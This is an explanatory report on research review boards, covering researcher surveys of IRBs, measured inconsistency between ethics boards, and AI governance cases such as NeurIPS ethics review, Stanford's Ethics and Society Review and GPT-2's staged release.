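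The 45 items also make it hard to tell how much the scientists wanted leniency, because none of them describes a board that approves nearly everything.

Keith-Spiegel and her colleagues had expected biomedical and social scientists to want different things, but found no such difference. A later survey also suggests that the two groups want similar things. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, Labude, Shen and colleagues (2020) put the same 45 items to people who all worked in biomedicine, whereas 64% of Keith-Spiegel's American sample were social or behavioural scientists. Speed came first again, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82.

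Having members of the public on the board came last in the American survey and again in Singapore, but it may matter more for hazard review than the items at the top of the list. On a hazard panel, a public member would be the person most likely to speak for the small-business owner who could lose his files. A panel designed entirely around researchers' wishes would probably have no such member, and would then have a weaker claim to decide on the owner's behalf, even if researchers thought well of it.

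### An ideal board and a real one

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher offered the 45 items to universities as the Institutional Review Board Researcher Assessment Tool, or IRB-RAT. Each researcher rates every item twice, first for its importance in an ideal board and then for how well it describes the actual one. The difference between the two ratings is a gap score.

Labude and colleagues sorted their results by importance and by the gap between ratings of an ideal board and the real one. They took the method from *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement*, a study of ten boards in the US veterans' health system. Suppose four authors rate a hazard panel on whether it fully explains the changes it demands. They give an ideal panel 7, 7, 6 and 6, and the real one 3, 5, 2 and 4. The gaps are 4, 2, 4 and 2, which average 3. If the panel also has a gap of 3 for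 correcting typing errors, but the authors rate the importance of this at only 4, it should improve its explanations first.

Koocher said in *How IRBs can improve investigators' opinion* (2006) that he and Keith-Spiegel did not want institutions to compare themselves with one another. A board was supposed to use the tool, make any needed changes and test itself again after a year. Keith-Spiegel estimated that year that 40 or 50 universities were using the tool.

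These are some of the results from Singapore, with each gap worked out from the average scores:

| Description of the board | Ideal | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews proposals promptly | 6.63 | 3.80 | 2.83 |
| Sees itself as the researcher's ally, not a hurdle | 6.40 | 3.76 | 2.64 |
| Has enough resources | 6.44 | 3.88 | 2.56 |
| Admits its errors and delays and corrects them | 6.50 | 4.11 | 2.39 |
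| Is open to reversing its decisions | 6.13 | 3.96 | 2.17 |
| Fully explains changes and refusals | 6.43 | 4.84 | 1.59 |
| Treats researchers with respect | 6.41 | 5.31 | 1.10 |
| Has more than one lay member | 4.51 | 4.83 | −0.32 |

Keith-Spiegel thought boards could improve their standing with a "fairly simple fix", mostly respect and better explanations, without many more staff. The Singapore results are less encouraging, because researchers already found their boards fairly respectful, and two of the three largest gaps were in speed and resources, which cost money to improve. But only 71 people finished the questionnaire, and nobody knows how many received it.

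Some of what researchers asked for is easy for a board to provide, though, such as a willingness to listen to an argument and admit that it might be wrong. A board once told Koocher to warn bereaved families in a study that he would have to report any child abuse he learned of. He thought the warning itself could hurt them. He calculated that the chance of an abusive family joining was below one in 1,000, so he wouldn't expect even one among his 120 families. He also asked whether the board demanded the same warning in medical studies of families. After hearing these arguments, the board gave way.

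Of the groups in these surveys, researchers who work only with data are probably the most similar to AI researchers. In Singapore, respondents with experience of such work rated their actual boards lower than other respondents did on 12 of the 45 items, including how well members knew the procedures and the law. They also cared more about having the board as an ally. Labude and colleagues suggested that boards may struggle with the technical side of this research, and that people who work with data and never deal directly with participants may be slower to see the value of review. A hazard panel is likely to face both problems.

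### When a board's scores improve

The University of Oregon has done roughly what Koocher recommended. Its survey used twelve statements that closely match the IRB-RAT's, but it asked only about the actual board and reversed the scale, so 1 is best and 7 is worst. The university's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* (2026) reports that average satisfaction with speed improved from 5.06 to 2.20 between spring 2023 and late 2025, and overall satisfaction from 4.30 to 2.40. Scores on all twelve statements also improved, including those for complete explanations (3.7 to 2.7), willingness to reverse decisions (4.6 to 3.7), and keeping personal bias out of reviews (3.2 to 2.7).

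Researchers there seem to have become happier, but only 66 people answered the survey in 2025, compared with 166 in 2023, and some of the angriest may have stopped answering. The office that helps run the reviews also ran the survey. It sorted the comments about difficulties and labelled the largest group "lack of understanding" of the requirements, though the researchers probably wouldn't have described their complaints that way.

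Such scores also make it hard to tell what a board has improved. When Liu and colleagues tested the Chinese version, the answers about actual boards had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.992. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different items go together, with a maximum of 1. With 45 items, 0.992 implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two of them. People who liked their board in one respect evidently liked it in nearly every other. So if a hazard panel halved its waiting time, authors might well rate it as less biased too, even if its members and decisions stayed the same.

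Researchers can't see some features of a board. The Singapore version let people answer "I don't know" about their actual board, and 37 of 73 did so when asked whether members with a conflict of interest stood aside. A hazard panel might have an excellent rule on this and get no credit for it, but it could tell a student which members stood aside from her case and why.

Researchers in different countries rank their wishes differently. *Exploring Researchers' Perspectives on Institutional Review Boards Functions in Saudi Arabia* lists respect for investigators among the most important items and seeking an outside evaluator among the least. In the 2022 survey from China, the 382 researchers who did not also work for a board gave their highest score, 6.30, to both acting on scientific misconduct and responding promptly when an investigator violates the board's decisions. Speed scored 6.28. This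 might mean that people who follow the rules want the board to deal with those who don't. But even their lowest-rated item scored 5.90, so the order means little. Most respondents had also had recent ethics training, which may have taught them which answers sound good.

### What AI researchers said in 2019

Nobody seems to have given AI researchers a questionnaire like this about hazard review. The best evidence on their attitudes is several years old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

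In one question, respondents rated how far they agreed that machine-learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, "should practice pre-publication review". The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of having informed, substantive and serious discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. About three in five agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

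That is a good deal of support for a practice that hardly existed in the field, but it is support for discussion. The part of the wording that Zhang and colleagues quoted doesn't mention anyone with the power to delay or withhold a paper. The student who broke the safeguards could sincerely agree that her university should discuss such things with her and still be furious when a conference panel held her paper for ninety days.

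Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should share. Each respondent saw three items from a list of seven:

- 84% thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time.
- Support was weaker for requiring them to share code and training data, which respondents on the whole thought researchers should be encouraged to release.
- Only 22% thought that researchers must share the trained model every time.

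If a hazard panel published the student's paper but limited access to her altered models, it would break a rule that few of these researchers held, whereas withholding the paper would break one that most of them held. But the question was about research in general, and someone who doesn't insist on sharing models may only be thinking of the trouble and expense.

Support for review was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety and those who wanted the field to give it more priority. The researchers a panel would find hardest to persuade were therefore probably less supportive than the average suggests. The low response rate could also have inflated support, if people who dislike this kind of oversight ignored the email. But the survey also covered immigration and forecasts of AI progress, so it shouldn't have attracted only people interested in governance. Zhang and colleagues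 compared the careers of those who replied and those who didn't, and found no worrying differences, although respondents were less cited and more often worked in universities. They couldn't compare the two groups' opinions.

The result dates from the year OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it feared misuse. Systems have become far more capable since then, which may have made more researchers willing to accept review. Others may have come to see review as an excuse for companies to keep secrets. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the question, so it isn't known which way opinion has moved.

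The nearest recent survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), is about conference peer review rather than hazard review. It asked researchers about conferences that publish their reviews and, in some cases, the rejected papers with their authors' names. One question was whether such openness should deter junk written by AI even if it also deterred some legitimate papers. The 648 people who answered leaned weakly towards yes. So machine-learning researchers will accept losing some legitimate papers to a filter, at least when it spares them work. Hazard review mostly protects strangers, so researchers might be less willing to accept such losses from it.

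### Wishes and behaviour

None of these surveys measured whether boards with the qualities researchers want receive more honest submissions. Satisfaction rose at Oregon, but the survey didn't cover whether applications became more complete. Speed, the most popular quality, could even work against honesty. If a panel decides in a week and asks no questions, the student may rate it highly for speed and never mention her cheaper variant.

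Rating items one by one also lets people rate everything highly. In Singapore, 44 of the 45 items scored above 4.9 out of 7. A panel with three reviewers and sixty papers can't provide everything, so it would learn more by asking authors whether they would prefer a decision in two weeks without a hearing or in six weeks with one.

Another problem is that few of the AI researchers who answered in 2019 can have had a paper held because of its hazards, so most were giving their opinion of something that happens to other people. Suppose that 590 of 1,000 authors support hazard review, and that a panel then holds 20 papers, 12 of them by supporters. If all 12 change their minds, support falls only from 59% to 57.8%, a change that a survey could easily miss. Yet those 20 authors are the ones with something dangerous to post. To find out what they think, the panel would have to question authors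 when they submit and again after the decision, and report separately the answers of those whose papers it held.

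## How inconsistent are review boards, and does it cost them legitimacy?

When a hazard panel holds a paper, its author will probably wonder whether another panel would have let it through. Consistency was the first of Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure, and two authors can check it themselves if they submit nearly the same method to two conferences. Ethics boards have reached different decisions on the same study for decades. There is much less evidence on AI papers, but in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, two sets of reviewers hardly agreed on which papers raised ethical concerns.

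### One study, many boards

A medical study at several American hospitals traditionally needed approval from each hospital's board, so researchers could compare the boards' answers. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American boards, some of which made this comparison.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one project on improving the quality of care through 14 boards. Twelve approved it by expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk research in which one or a few members decide, and the other two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. The boards took 14 days on average to approve the project, but the local investigators had taken 45 days on average to submit it. Patel and colleagues thought unclear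 definitions and differing readings of the regulations might explain this. If so, much of the delay before submission arose because investigators couldn't tell what their boards would want.

Review boards often differ over wording. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two studies that went to a total of 35 boards. Of the 19 boards for the first study, 11 asked for no changes and 7 wanted changes to the consent documents. Across both studies, about a third of the 65 changes to consent documents concerned readability, grammar and the like. An investigator who has to reword a sentence for one hospital but not another has little reason to think the rewording protects anyone.

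Boards sometimes disagree about more serious matters, such as whether a study needs patients' consent. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that in PARITY, a study at hospitals in poorer countries, 44 of 60 boards were willing to waive consent and 16 were not. Among hospitals that took part, 82% had a board that would waive consent, compared with 47% of those that didn't. A board's refusal to waive consent may have kept some hospitals out, though the hospitals that didn't take part may also have had less money or fewer staff.

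### Twelve boards, one application

Some of the variation could arise because different people submit the study and answer the board's questions at different hospitals. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided most of this problem in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* by sending an identical application to 12 UK boards and standardising their own written replies. The boards had agreed to take part in such an exercise, but their members didn't know that this application was the test.

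The trial was meant to test whether premature babies should keep receiving milk during a blood transfusion. Practice already varied among British doctors. To recruit enough babies, Gale and colleagues proposed opt-out consent, under which a baby would join unless the parents objected. Nine boards eventually approved the trial and three refused it, all because they considered opt-out consent invalid. No board objected to the use of electronic patient records, and the only one that questioned the short information sheet later accepted it. The boards' final disagreement was therefore over whether opt-out consent was valid. Only 27 of the 88 boards invited had agreed to take part, so these 12 boards may not have been typical.

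The Health Research Authority, which coordinates the boards in England, also runs exercises in which boards knowingly review the same real application. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises alongside the trial in babies. In the table, a "provisional" opinion means the board wanted answers or changes before it decided. The last column compares every pair of boards. For example, 12 boards make 66 pairs, and in 27 of them one board approved the trial and the other refused it.

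| Application | Opinions | Chance that two boards picked at random would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Milk during transfusions | 9 approved, 3 refused | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 9 provisional, 6 refused | 51% |
| Boxes for newborns who sleep beside a parent | 15 provisional, 5 refused | 39% |

Boards would probably differ less on ordinary applications, since each of the applications tested here contained something unfamiliar or contentious. In the two official exercises, the boards also couldn't question the researchers, who might have reassured them. Most of the boards that disliked how Gale's information sheet described the benefits of taking part accepted new wording.

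The boards differed even more in what they raised. In the herbal medicine exercise, they raised 130 separate themes, only eight of which came up at more than half the boards. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each board's themes that most boards had raised. It averaged 0.23 for the herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleeping boxes and 0.32 for the trial in babies. If hazard panels behaved similarly, a letter to the student with ten concerns about her paper might contain only two to four that most other panels would share. The rest could be valuable points that other panels had missed, or the preferences of that panel's members. Trace and Kolstoe also found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions led to different opinions, so a researcher who asked why her study had failed review might not have got a good answer.

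### Agreement beyond chance

An exercise with one application shows how boards differ on that application, but a conference needs to know how often its panels would agree across many papers. The percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two panels that each approve most papers for publication will agree on most of them by chance.

Suppose two hazard panels separately judge the same 100 papers and each holds 20, by delaying, cutting or withholding them:

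| | Panel B holds | Panel B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A holds | 8 | 12 |
| Panel A publishes | 12 | 68 |

The panels agree on 76 papers. But if each had picked its 20 out of a hat, they would still have agreed on about 68, by holding the same 4 and publishing the same 64. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

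(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

These panels have a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The rows of the table are more informative for an author. Panel B would hold 40% (8 of 20) of the papers that panel A holds, compared with 15% (12 of 80) of the papers that panel A publishes, so the panels are evidently responding to real differences between papers. But a student who withdraws her paper after panel A holds it, and submits it unchanged to panel B, has a 60% chance of getting it published. This is the "shopping" between boards that Spellecy and May described, and inconsistency makes it worthwhile.

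A conference could send every paper to both panels, but it would then need a rule for split decisions. If one objection is enough to hold a paper, the conference will hold 32 papers in 100. If both panels must object, it will hold 8. Disagreements between the panels would burden authors under the first rule and people like the small-business owner under the second.

### What NeurIPS measured

NeurIPS has measured this kind of noise in its ordinary peer review. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 conference's review process, randomly chose 10% of submissions and sent each to two independent committees that didn't know about the experiment (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same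 acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.35. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted.

A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference had found a split on 25.9% of papers, so the process hadn't obviously become noisier as the field grew. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large AI conference. Its simulated pairs of committees disagreed at close to the 2021 rate.

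These committees were mostly judging scientific merit, but reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and they were less consistent about that. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6. The two sets agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 96%, but 840 of those were papers that neither had flagged. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.11.

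That figure is fragile, because it would have been about 0.25 if the reviewers had agreed on three more papers. The flag covered privacy, discrimination and plagiarism as well as harmful uses, and Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that reviewers were unsure what to flag. So the result shows how unreliably ordinary reviewers notice a problem, and trained ethics reviewers who looked at the same paper might agree much better. That unreliability still matters for any hazard panel that sees only the papers reviewers send it. The student's paper might never reach such a panel, while a colleague with a less dangerous method might wait ninety days because one of his reviewers was more alert.

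Rare decisions may be especially arbitrary. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for the conference's highlighted presentations, and agreed on only 3. This was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for acceptance in general. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that choosing highlights may be more subjective than deciding which papers to accept. Still, if a hazard panel expects to hold three papers in a hundred, another panel might not choose the same three.

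### Noise, bias and local difference

Boards can disagree because of noise, meaning the result depends on who happened to review the study and what they noticed. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of their responses, the members said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. More discussion may not settle a borderline case, but a panel can have a second expert check the paper for missed facts.

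Bias is a consistent tendency in one direction, and kappa can't detect it if both panels share it. In *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985), the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin tested for bias by sending invented proposals to 157 university ethics boards. The proposals varied in how politically sensitive the subject was and whether the study raised ethical problems in its treatment of participants. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals, mainly because of the political effect the findings might have. Under US regulations, boards should not consider long-range effects of this kind.

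A hazard panel has to consider the effects of findings because its job is to judge them, and this makes bias harder to prove. If a panel holds back a paper showing that a popular free model is easy to corrupt, its members may fear that criminals will use the paper, or they may dislike that it helps people who want to ban such models. One could test for this bias as Ceci and his colleagues did, by giving panels two versions of a paper with the same method and danger but findings that favour opposite sides.

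Boards often defend their decisions by citing local differences, which can be a good reason to disagree. Countries have different laws on consent, and a hospital may serve patients who need different explanations. This defence is weaker for hazard review, because a paper that is online in one country is usually online everywhere, and the student's method is no more dangerous at one conference than at another. Two panels could still reasonably differ if the developers had fixed the fault between the two reviews, or if only one conference could check who downloaded the code.

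### Should boards agree at all?

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan describe what they call the decision-maker's dilemma. A board that regularly faces complicated moral decisions can follow something like an algorithm, which ensures consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, or use discretion, which lets those factors in but produces inconsistent decisions. They compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where judges face a similar choice, and argue for discretion with safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

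A hazard panel would face the same dilemma. If every conference held any paper that came with working attack code, their decisions would be highly consistent, and they would also hold the student's code even when identical code had been public for a year. A panel with discretion could take the earlier release into account, but another might reasonably decide that a tidier copy would still help criminals.

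The argument is persuasive for cases like opt-out consent, where boards weighed the same facts and came to different moral conclusions. It doesn't justify decisions that depend on whether one member read the appendix, or excuse boards for applying the same written rule differently. In the herbal medicine exercise, boards interpreted the word "storage" in the UK's Human Tissue Act differently, and one ruling from the Health Research Authority could have settled its meaning without taking away anyone's judgement.

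Boards can also agree with each other and still review poorly. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews didn't compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. Two boards that both skip this comparison will agree more often than two that attempt it. GAO, the US government's audit office, has also reported that the two federal agencies overseeing the boards hadn't assessed how well review protects people, partly because they had no validated measures. The lack of such measures makes it tempting to work on consistency, which is easier to count.

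### What researchers notice

Researchers who deal with several boards notice the differences between them. In *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment*, everyone interviewed about running clinical trials brought up approvals, and inconsistency in the UK was a significant irritation. The researchers who recruited patients couldn't say with confidence that it had harmed recruitment. One clinician thought boards felt obliged to adjust leaflets to justify their position. In *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2011), an American writer complained that a dozen boards had all wanted revisions to one educational brochure, and that one had rejected it for containing the word "hope".

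Some researchers don't complain about inconsistent review. In *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers*, a British team reports that local boards worked in very different ways. The team felt powerless to object in case it jeopardised their project, so the boards would have seen no sign of their annoyance.

It is less clear that this irritation leads researchers to believe that boards have no right to decide. In a survey summarised by the National Academies, 43% of biomedical researchers and 49% of behavioural and social scientists said that their board, at least to some extent, made judgements it wasn't qualified to make. Only 28% and 21% of board members from those fields, respectively, agreed. Researchers also tended to think less of boards that often asked for information or changes. Yet at least 96% of every group thought that review had protected participants to some extent,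 so researchers can evidently object to a board's judgements and still see a point in having one. Testing whether inconsistency reduces boards' legitimacy would require asking the same researchers how consistent their boards were and whether they felt bound to obey them, preferably before and after they received conflicting decisions.

AI researchers might notice conflicting decisions sooner than most researchers because they routinely get a second opinion on their papers, while a doctor whose hospital has one board may never learn what another would have decided. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues, according to the conference's chairs. If one conference calls a paper dangerous and the next publishes it unchanged, its author will want to know why. She can at least see where the two differed if the first gave specific reasons,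 but if it cited only "safety concerns", she may conclude that its decision was arbitrary even when it was right.

### One board, precedents and software

One remedy is to let a single board decide for every site. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. Since 2020, the revised Common Rule has required most federally funded American studies at several institutions to use a single board. This should spare investigators from contradictory letters, but it doesn't make the decision less arbitrary. The UK already used one board for each multi-site study when Gale and colleagues ran their experiment. Outside the experiment, they would have applied to only one of the 12 boards, with a one in four chance of choosing one that refused. If refused, they would never have known that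 most of the other boards disagreed.

AI conferences could recognise one another's hazard decisions, as two of the boards in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* did when they accepted the coordinating centre's decision on the first study without reviewing it again. The student could then no longer take a held paper to a more lenient panel. But if the first panel was wrong, no second panel would correct the mistake, so she would need a proper appeal.

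Boards can also check their own past decisions. The trade article *Consistency is latest buzzword in IRB reviews* describes a board that asks applicants for the reference number of any similar project it has reviewed, because members may not remember it. According to *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, a policy committee at Ohio State University discusses widespread inconsistencies between the university's boards and decides how they should handle the issue in future. Both practices are sensible, but showing that they work would require counting conflicting decisions before and after their adoption. A hazard panel that asks applicants for precedents should probably also search its own records, since applicants will naturally cite the most lenient precedent they can find.

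AI-assisted screening could reduce the inconsistency that NeurIPS found in its ethics flags by applying the same questions to every paper, so that a flag no longer depended on which reviewers the paper drew. But the program would also repeat its mistakes on every paper. If it looked mainly for words such as "attack", it would flag a harmless survey of defences and miss a dangerous method with a dull title, and authors would soon learn which words to avoid. Two runs of the program might agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong. A conference could check for missed hazards by having people review a random sample of the papers the program passed.

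## How have AI researchers received reviews by conferences and universities?

AI researchers have some experience of being reviewed for harm, though reviewers have rarely stopped anyone from publishing. Most of the evidence comes from three cases. The conference NeurIPS has asked authors about the social effects of their work since 2020. Stanford University has required a discussion of the risks to society as a condition of some grants. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, which annoyed researchers who wanted the whole model at once.

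| | NeurIPS | Stanford | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers had to do | Write about the effects of their paper, and later fill in a checklist | Name risks to society and commit to reducing them | Wait up to nine months for the largest model |
| Who judged | Reviewers, with the conference's chairs deciding the hardest cases | Faculty from several disciplines | OpenAI |
| Power | To reject a paper or set conditions | To hold up a grant | To keep the model private |
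| When | After the work | Before the work | After the work |
| Response | Mixed, with some ridicule | Mostly favourable | Divided, with some suspicion of OpenAI's motives |

### Two hours on the effects of one's work

The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers required all authors to discuss the good and bad consequences of their work. It also warned that the conference might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, according to *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, a forum post that quotes the call. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. The organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews and an ethical flag to a group of advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the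 authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

These two rules are compatible but easy to confuse. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) seem to have confused them in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, where they wrote that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the broader impact requirement, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half said it wasn't difficult. But more than 75% of those who had submitted believed reviewers did not consider it, and almost 90% were unclear how reviewers would judge it. One commented, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others called it a bureaucratic constraint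 or a burden on already overworked people. Some theorists found it pointless to speculate about applications so far from their work. Those who liked the requirement said it made them think about the effects of their research.

Abuhamad and Rheault distributed the survey through social media and researchers' own channels, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The complaints are still informative because the statement required so little of authors, and few of them can have been angry about having a paper rejected because of it. They seem to have objected mainly to writing something they felt unqualified to write and thought nobody would read.

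Authors' behavior the next year is better evidence than what they said. The dataset that accompanies *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) contains all 1,898 statements from 2020. In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative effects but no longer required it, and Liu and colleagues found a discussion of social impact in only 768 accepted papers, or 32.9%. This suggests that much of the compliance in 2020 was grudging. But the comparison is imperfect, because the discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which NeurIPS had raised by a page, and some authors may have had nothing negative to report.

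The third who wrote a statement when no rule required it came closer to willing compliance, though their statements were often thin. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of them, often as if these users were beyond their control. They proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11%, and in five statements, about 2%, they described one they had already put into practice. A hazard panel would not learn about the student's cheaper variant from a general paragraph about misuse.

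### From a statement to a second opinion

NeurIPS changed the requirement partly in response to authors' feedback, so authors had a voice in the process and could see its effect. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist let them answer "no" to many questions without risking rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about a paper's limitations.

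NeurIPS 2021 recruited 105 ethics reviewers. They could comment on a flagged paper and discuss it with the authors, but only the programme chairs could reject it. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected another paper because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. A separate track for datasets rejected one paper partly on ethical grounds.

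Some authors told the chairs that the ethics reviews had helped them. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 reviews (31%), but many reviews had found nothing wrong, and authors who already expected a rejection because of their technical scores had little reason to argue about ethics. Authors withdrew 29% of the flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. The difference may reflect weaker papers rather than resentment, since some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, and weak papers are more likely to be withdrawn.

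Ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more than the ordinary reviewers who flagged the papers did. When two ethics reviewers examined the same paper, they disagreed about 26% of the time on whether it had an ethical problem. That is a kappa of roughly 0.49, compared with 0.11 for the flags in the conference's consistency experiment. So reviewers were least consistent in choosing which papers to examine.

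In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged. For more than 112 flagged papers, reviewers had given no reason, and the form had no box for one. People were still asking whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone, two years after four papers had been rejected for that reason. Reviewers flagged 4.37% of submissions in 2022 and 3.77%, or 502 papers, in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023).

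The rules have since become more formal. NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, and its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* included safety and security among the risks to assess. According to its main-track handbook, NeurIPS expects authors to follow the code, which also informs the submission checklist. An undated copy of the checklist guidelines states that the conference will reject without review any paper that lacks the checklist.

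In 2026, NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted can choose whether to publish their ethics reviews (NeurIPS, 2026). This protects authors from public suspicion over a flag that may be mistaken, but it also makes it hard for them to find out whether the conference treated similar papers the same way. Liu and colleagues met this difficulty in 2021, when the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers were private.

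### A condition on grant money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, or ESR, intervenes much earlier. It began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and society review*, described how it worked and evaluated its first year:

1. Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society or to groups within it, and commit to ways of reducing them.
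2. After HAI has judged the technical merits, a panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and responds.
3. The panel either recommends releasing the money or asks for further discussion. Researchers can't receive the grant until they have completed the process.

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals that year and, according to The Stanford Daily, asked 16 of the teams to go through further rounds. In surveys and interviews, every researcher said they were willing to submit future projects to the ESR, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their research. Both results come from a small group. Their margins of error, 87 to 100% and 37 to 77%, are consistent with a sample of about 26 people, about 15 of whom reported an influence.

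The margins of error don't account for bias. Selection bias is likely because the respondents had applied to an institute whose purpose is to make AI serve people. A researcher who thought such discussions a waste of time could have looked for funding elsewhere. Applicants also had a practical reason to say they would submit again, since refusing would mean giving up the institute's grants.

Courtesy bias, the tendency to tell people what they would like to hear, may have raised the figures further. Bernstein and his colleagues evaluated a process that they had set up themselves, at the university where the respondents worked, so a respondent might have called the panel useful when it had only been easy to get through. Courtesy probably affected the 58% less than the 100%, because 42% evidently felt free not to claim any influence. An outsider could check the claims of influence by comparing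 each research plan before and after the panel's comments.

Voluntary requests for review are more convincing. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had brought projects to the board outside the grant process, though it didn't say how many. Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to a US government agency by people who run or work with the ESR, described one team in more detail. The team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help.

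The student behaved much as a hazard panel would want, although the people who told the story had a strong incentive to choose a flattering one. By then, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. The submission included no new survey of their opinions, so the evidence on approval still comes mainly from the first year.

The ESR also found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the HAI projects it reviewed, while NeurIPS reviewers flagged fewer than 5% of papers for ethical concerns of any kind. The two processes covered different projects and asked different questions. A panel that asks all applicants how their work might go wrong will hear about far more risks than one that relies on reviewers to raise concerns. It can do this without alienating applicants only if naming a risk usually leads to advice. If every admitted risk delayed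 the project, applicants would soon report fewer risks.

### The objections to GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a larger version in May, and the rest as it studied the risks with outside partners. All four sizes were public within nine months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the approach caused debate, though some researchers still recommend it.

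Most of the critics wanted to use or examine someone else's model and, unlike the researchers at NeurIPS or Stanford, had no work of their own under review.

Some critics objected to the outcome because outside researchers couldn't properly check OpenAI's results or develop defences without the full model, and they doubted that the danger justified withholding it. They also argued that others could soon build the same thing. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University did release their own version of the largest model, about three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, so it may have exaggerated the risk. But it had held back the most capable versions for part of the time, so the finding isn't evidence of what would have happened if it had released them immediately.

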